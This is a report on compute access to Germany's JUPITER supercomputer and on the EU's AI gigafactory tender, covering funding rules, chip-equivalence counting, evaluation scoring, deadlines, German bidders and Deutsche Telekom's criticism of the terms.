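An ordinary project can't expect to get all of JUPITER for a week. On 512 nodes, or 2,048 GPUs, the same run would take about 89 days. The constraint is computing time rather than memory. The usual training method needs about 1,120 gigabytes for this model, which 12 GPUs could hold, though without much working space.

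Either way, the run's 4.4 million GPU-hours are 2.1 per cent of what JUPITER can supply in a year. More than 100 projects were using the machine when it opened. If 100 projects shared it equally, each would get about 2.1 million GPU-hours a year, so this run would use more than two years of one project's share, not counting test runs. An applicant would have to convince the reviewers that one language model deserves as much computing time as two projects in a field such as climate research.

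At the €2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, the time is worth about €11 million. If the German side gave it to a company for free, the aid would far exceed the de minimis limit, so the company would need a different exception or would have to pay.

### What has run on it so far

More than 30 projects, 15 of them chosen by EuroHPC, tested JUPITER in an early-access programme before it opened. The projects came from chemistry, physics, engineering, climate research and large-scale AI, and used the time mainly to adapt their software to the new chips. In November 2026, Jülich reported that two projects run on JUPITER were nominated for Gordon Bell awards, the best-known prizes in supercomputing.

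This is good evidence that scientists can use the machine at full scale, but the evidence for AI is weaker. EuroHPC's launch announcement lists multilingual European language models among the intended uses, and Lambrecht said that large European initiatives could now train their own models, but neither named a finished one. The number of projects is also weak evidence, since a project could be a short test or a run of several months.

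Lambrecht also said that Germany and Europe could now train the largest AI models independently and compete with the US and China on an equal footing. JUPITER can train a 70-billion-parameter model, as the example above shows. But estimates for training the largest models of 2025 exceed 10²⁶ calculations, and a run of that size would occupy every GPU in JUPITER for about four months, leaving none for climate scientists and other users. JUPITER lets European groups train serious models of their own, which they could hardly do on a service centre's cluster, but it does not let them compete equally with the leading American companies.

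### American chips, ageing and the needs of companies

The Next Platform's *Peeling The Covers Off Germany’s Exascale “Jupiter” Supercomputer* describes JUPITER as basically an Nvidia machine and a sign of how hard it is for Europe to become independent in chips. Nvidia supplies both the GPUs and the network that connects them. If Rißka's node counts are right, even most of the CPU part will be American.

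ParTec, which helped build the machine, replies that JUPITER is based mainly on European research and development. This is partly true, since the Jülich centre developed the modular architecture in EU-funded projects and a French company built the system around the chips. But a European buyer could replace the company that assembles the racks more easily than it could replace Nvidia. Lambrecht argues more convincingly that JUPITER provides control over data and models. A research group can train on it without sending its data to an American cloud provider, whoever made the chips. But Jülich will again depend on Nvidia when it needs spare parts, software updates or a successor to JUPITER.

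SiPearl advertises Rhea1 as free of back doors and "kill switches", which would let someone disable a processor remotely. heise online points out that nobody has ever found a kill switch in processors from companies like AMD and Intel. Security of supply is a stronger reason for a European processor, but Rhea1 is five years late and does not yet offer much of it.

JUPITER will also age quickly. Lambrecht says supercomputers are replaced after about five years on average, which would put JUPITER's replacement around 2030. A system with fewer than half as many chips, using Nvidia's newer B200, could already match the Booster for training. JUPITER may lose its place as Europe's fastest machine when Alice Recoque, the second European exascale system, arrives in France in 2027.

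Lambrecht replies that the modular design lets Jülich add new technology as it comes. JARVIS is an example, and the containers should make later additions easier. But a new module does not make the old GPUs faster. Replacing the Booster would probably cost hundreds of millions of euros again, and the funders would have to agree again on how to split the bill.

Companies' most important complaint is that the access rules come from scientific research. Scientific review can be too slow for a start-up that needs computing time next month, and the duty to publish can rule out a commercial project if the company doesn't want competitors to read about its results. The AI factory and paid access are sensible answers to these problems. Before planning around JUPITER, a company should still ask the factory how soon it can start and whether it may keep the trained model to itself.

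## Bidding for an EU AI gigafactory in Germany

The German government wants at least one of the EU's planned AI gigafactories, each at least three times as powerful as JUPITER, and has promised €1 billion towards it. Consortia have until 30 December 2026 to bid for a large site, according to a press report, and until 4 February 2027 for a medium-sized one. Several German companies are interested, but Deutsche Telekom says its investors cannot finance a site on the current terms.

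### From the announcement to the call

The European Commission announced the programme in February 2025. The Commission planned a €20 billion fund for four or five sites, each with about 100,000 latest-generation AI chips, and at first asked only for expressions of interest. Five German technology companies had planned a joint gigafactory, but the project failed and separate initiatives followed, according to heise's *Bavaria and Vienna apply as locations for EU-funded AI gigafactories*. Bavaria entered a bid called Blue Swan with a consortium that included Investa, a property company that develops data centres. According to heise, the industry does not consider Bavaria ideal for such large data centres because industrial electricity is expensive and the grid has bottlenecks.

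The formal selection was due to begin in late 2025, but EuroHPC first needed a legal mandate, which it received in January 2026. On 30 July it launched a call for up to seven sites, and it hopes that public money will attract more than €20 billion of private investment (EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026)). EuroHPC also expects the sites to be spread over at least seven member states, so German bidders are probably competing with each other for a single place.

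### Two sizes of gigafactory

The call has two lots, and each site grows in two phases. The table follows EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), with sizes in H100-equivalents.

| | Lot 1, medium | Lot 2, large |
|---|---|---|
| Sites planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power for computing, phase 2 | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
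| EU money per site, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

EU law requires a gigafactory to have three to four times as many advanced processors as the strongest AI factory. EuroHPC counts JUPITER as equivalent to about 24,000 H100s, and it rounded the resulting range of 72,000 to 96,000 up to 75,000 to 100,000. A consortium can spread its gigafactory over several sites or countries, but one site must have at least 75,000 on its own.

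The number of actual chips can be much smaller, because EuroHPC counts each chip in Nvidia's GB300 system as 4.55 H100s and each chip in the newer Vera Rubin system as 7.26. A large site would therefore need only about 13,800 Vera Rubin chips, which is fewer than JUPITER has and far fewer than the 100,000 latest chips in the 2025 plan.

The conversion also overstates how fast newer chips are at ordinary training, because it counts 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does not support and which is useful mainly for running finished models. A B200 counts as 3.2 H100s but is only about 2.3 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. A site with 31,250 B200s would therefore count as having 100,000 H100s, but its speed in 16-bit training would match that of roughly 71,000.

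### Buying computing time instead of paying for a building

The consortium pays for the building, the computers and the running costs. The EU and the participating countries then buy computing time in regular instalments over five years. EuroHPC had considered an upfront grant for the hardware as an alternative, but the tender provides only for purchases.

The EU may contribute up to 17 per cent of the consortium's spending on computing equipment, including racks, software and computer cooling. The participating countries must at least match the EU's share. To receive the maximum €1 billion from the EU, a large site would need about €5.9 billion of such equipment. EuroHPC puts the total investment per gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more, so a site at the lower end would get less than the maximum.

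Only the phase 1 funding is firm, at €1 billion from the EU across all seven sites. Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034. Once that money is available, a consortium has 12 months to expand its site.

The public buyers will use part of their computing time for a managed platform where developers can train and adapt models and experts can access the hardware directly. The rest is for ready-to-use models aimed at public authorities and smaller companies. The first contract splits the time equally between the two at medium sites and 60 to 40 at large ones.

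### What Germany's €1 billion buys

In August 2026 the research ministry said the federal government had raised its funding by about €200 million to €1 billion (*Bund stockt KI-Gigafactory-Förderung auf eine Milliarde Euro auf*, 2026). The increase was probably made because a host country needs exactly €1 billion to match the EU's maximum for one large site over both phases, or for two medium ones. The July version of the tender did not yet include the list of national commitments, so it does not show how Germany would divide the money.

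Under the tender, the money would buy computing time, which Germany could allocate as it liked. At the €2.50 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, €1 billion buys 400 million GPU-hours. Germany's half of JUPITER, for which the German funders paid €250 million, could supply about 515 million over five years. A gigafactory would have to charge about 50 cents per H100-equivalent hour to match that price. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the gigafactory's price also covers managed services and a return for investors, and newer chips should bring it well below €2.50. But it suggests that the ministry is paying to have the site in Germany as well as for computing time.

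### Why Germany cannot choose the winner

A bid is eligible only if the host country has formally committed to pay its share. The commitment is binding wherever in the country the site is, and the federal government and the Länder can decide between themselves who pays. If no German bid wins, the commitment lapses, though Germany could still buy computing time from sites in other countries.

Independent experts and a financial institution assess the bids, and the governing board of EuroHPC JU makes the decision. Member states have no role in evaluating the bids or selecting the winners. In guidance written before the call, EuroHPC cites fairness and state-aid law as the reasons. Support counts as state aid only if a government is responsible for the decision to grant it. A government that promises to pay for whichever bid wins on its territory can argue that it did not favour any company.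 EuroHPC warns that even limiting a commitment to single-country projects would weaken this argument.

This makes the position of the Länder awkward. Bavaria is involved in a consortium and wants a site in Schweinfurt, while North Rhine-Westphalia was in talks with two consortia in July and promised to support any bid they made (Unternehmen-Heute's *Bundesregierung pocht auf Zuschlag für KI-Superrechenzentren*). EuroHPC's guidance tells member states not to discuss the content of future bids with particular consortia. It does not mention regional governments in this context, so a consortium with a Land as partner would be wise to get legal advice. The tender also requires bidders to declare any land, equipment or staff that public bodies provide.

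### Rules on ownership, security and safety

Each consortium needs a coordinator established in the EU and controlled by EU owners. Veto rights and financial dependence count as control, as does a majority of shares. The facilities must be in the EU. Other partners can come from a list of countries that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China.

The operator must keep operational data inside the EU and under the law of a member state. Its own staff or the coordinator's must run the critical systems from within the EU, and it may not subcontract core technical operations or data processing to companies outside the EU. Bidders should have a European-controlled software platform running within four years of opening. European chips are optional, which is realistic given the delays to Rhea1.

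The rules on data and sovereignty have a large exception for major commercial customers. An American cloud company could rent part of a gigafactory and run its own services there without following all of these rules. The operator would still have to screen the end users, and a public oversight body would have to approve agreements with non-EU companies that raised security concerns. The exception makes it easier to find customers for the site, but it weakens the promise of European independence.

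The tender is less demanding on AI safety. The project must comply with the EU's AI Act, and bidders earn points for guardrails, safety compliance tools and audits in the service that offers ready-made models. That whole service is worth at most 6.25 of the 100 points in the final score. Guardrails on ready-made models do nothing about a dangerous model that a customer trains on rented GPUs. The tender relies mainly on the AI Act and user screening to address that risk.

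### Preparing a bid

The entry requirements are modest for a project of this size. The partners together need an average annual turnover above €200 million and must have built and operated a data centre of at least 5 megawatts in the past three years. They also need at least €5 million in revenue over that period from selling data-centre services to a range of customers. EuroHPC prefers the partners to set up a joint company. If they do, it must exist before the deadline.

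The evaluation has two stages. In the first, technical quality and financial feasibility count for 40 per cent each, and the effect on Europe's AI sector for 20 per cent. A bid needs at least 60 points out of 100, and there are minimum scores for each part. The final score is then

0.5 × quality + 0.25 × scale and service + 0.25 × price

where each item is a score out of 100. For the price, EuroHPC divides the hourly rate for a chip by its H100-equivalent. A GB300 at €6 an hour comes to €1.32, so it beats an H100 at €2.50. If €1.32 were the lowest price, it would score 100 and the H100 would score 53.

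A bid for a large site also gains 10 points in the final score if the consortium plans for 70,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 200,000 in phase 2 instead of the minimum. The cap on EU funding stays the same, so the consortium has to find other customers for most of the extra capacity.

### Deadlines

The original deadline for both lots was 12 November 2026. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027, to give member states time to complete their budget procedures and commit money. The deadline for large sites was then 3 December (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). In late November EuroHPC extended the deadline for large sites to 30 December, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht* of 3 December, which summarises a Handelsblatt story.

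The two dates for large sites are consistent because EuroHPC's notice is older than the reported extension. Bidders should still check the date on the EU's tender portal, because late bids are rejected automatically. Anyone who started a bid before the 5 November change must create it again, because EuroHPC replaced the submission links and will ignore the old drafts.

Before it extended the deadlines, EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027. Sites must open within 18 months after their contracts are signed. If EuroHPC signs in mid-2027, the sites must open by the end of 2028.

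### The German bidders

When the call opened, Elektronikpraxis' *EU startet KI-Gigafactories* (2026) named three German applicants: Telekom, the cloud provider Ionos and Schwarz Digits, the IT division of the Schwarz Group. Polarise (2026), a cloud company in Düsseldorf, announced plans to bid as part of a consortium. These were statements of intent, so a company can still drop out.

Schwarz looks best prepared because it is already building its data centre in Lübbenau. The planned 200-megawatt connection should provide enough power for a large site, and the company could use the building even if its bid fails.

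Hochtief, a construction company in Essen, was preparing a bid for a large site and negotiating with Vodafone, Unternehmen-Heute reported on 20 October. Its Spanish parent company, ACS, planned a separate bid with Telefónica and the bank Santander. EuroHPC allows this only if the two companies prepare their bids independently. By 3 December, Vodafone and Ionos had left Hochtief's consortium, according to three insiders quoted by Handelsblatt. The companies declined to comment, and it is unclear whether Hochtief will continue with other partners. It would have to find them before the deadline because, with few exceptions, EuroHPC rejects bids whose members change afterwards.

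### Telekom's objection

Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, would build a gigafactory in Bavaria but criticised the tender in November 2026, as Bernhard reported in *Ausverkauft*. Höttges said public buyers were originally meant to use 30 to 35 per cent of the site, but that this now applied only to the computing part and came to 10 to 15 per cent at most. He also said operators had to keep 60 per cent of capacity free for the public sector, which would leave expensive hardware idle. Telekom has not made an investment decision.

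The tender does not guarantee any percentage of capacity, but his first figure is plausible. The 30 to 35 per cent probably refers to the two public contributions of 17 per cent each, which together cover up to 34 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment. Suppose a new chip costs €50,000, including its share of the servers and network. The public buyers can then spend up to €17,000 on it over five years. A pricing example in the tender uses €2.50 an hour for the managed platform and €3.50 for ready-made models, or €3 on average:

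17,000 ÷ 3 ≈ 5,700 hours

5,700 ÷ 43,800 hours in five years ≈ 13 per cent

At €4 an hour, the share would be about 10 per cent. The operator can sell the rest to companies, so this is the minimum use of the site, not a forecast. But the firm commitments are small. For a large site, the EU's €200 million and an equal national contribution come to 8 to 10 per cent of a €4–5 billion investment.

The 60 per cent figure looks like a misunderstanding. In the tender's rules on funding and services, it is the managed platform's share of the computing time that public buyers purchase at a large site. If they bought 13 per cent of the site's capacity, the platform would account for about 8 per cent of the total. The tender asks operators to give very large public training runs priority, in one undivided block, but only as far as possible and by mutual agreement. The July version did not yet include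 the model contract, so bidders should check whether the contract contains a stricter obligation.

EuroHPC does not seem to have replied to Höttges publicly. In the tender, it argues that an advance commitment from public buyers gives operators significant financial security, and that they should offer low prices in return. This is reasonable for the capacity that the public sector buys, but a bank still would not know who will pay for the other 85 to 90 per cent.

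Telekom's own data centre in Munich suggests there is demand. It opened in February 2026 after an investment of about €1 billion and was sold out by November. Siemens and Daimler Truck are among its customers, and developers are training the German language model Soofi there. Telekom is spending almost €250 million more to double the number of high-performance chips and raise the power to 20 megawatts, and is planning a third stage. Ferri Abolhassan, the board member responsible, said he could easily fill another six or seven floors.

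This weakens Telekom's case for a larger public guarantee, and Höttges had a reason to bargain while the tender was open. But a large gigafactory needs at least 150 megawatts, more than seven times as much as Munich after the expansion. Abolhassan said money, land and even electricity were available, and the hard part was finding enough customers to pay back the investment. Telekom could add capacity in Munich as orders came in, whereas the winner of a large site must commit to 100,000 H100-equivalents before it knows who will use them.
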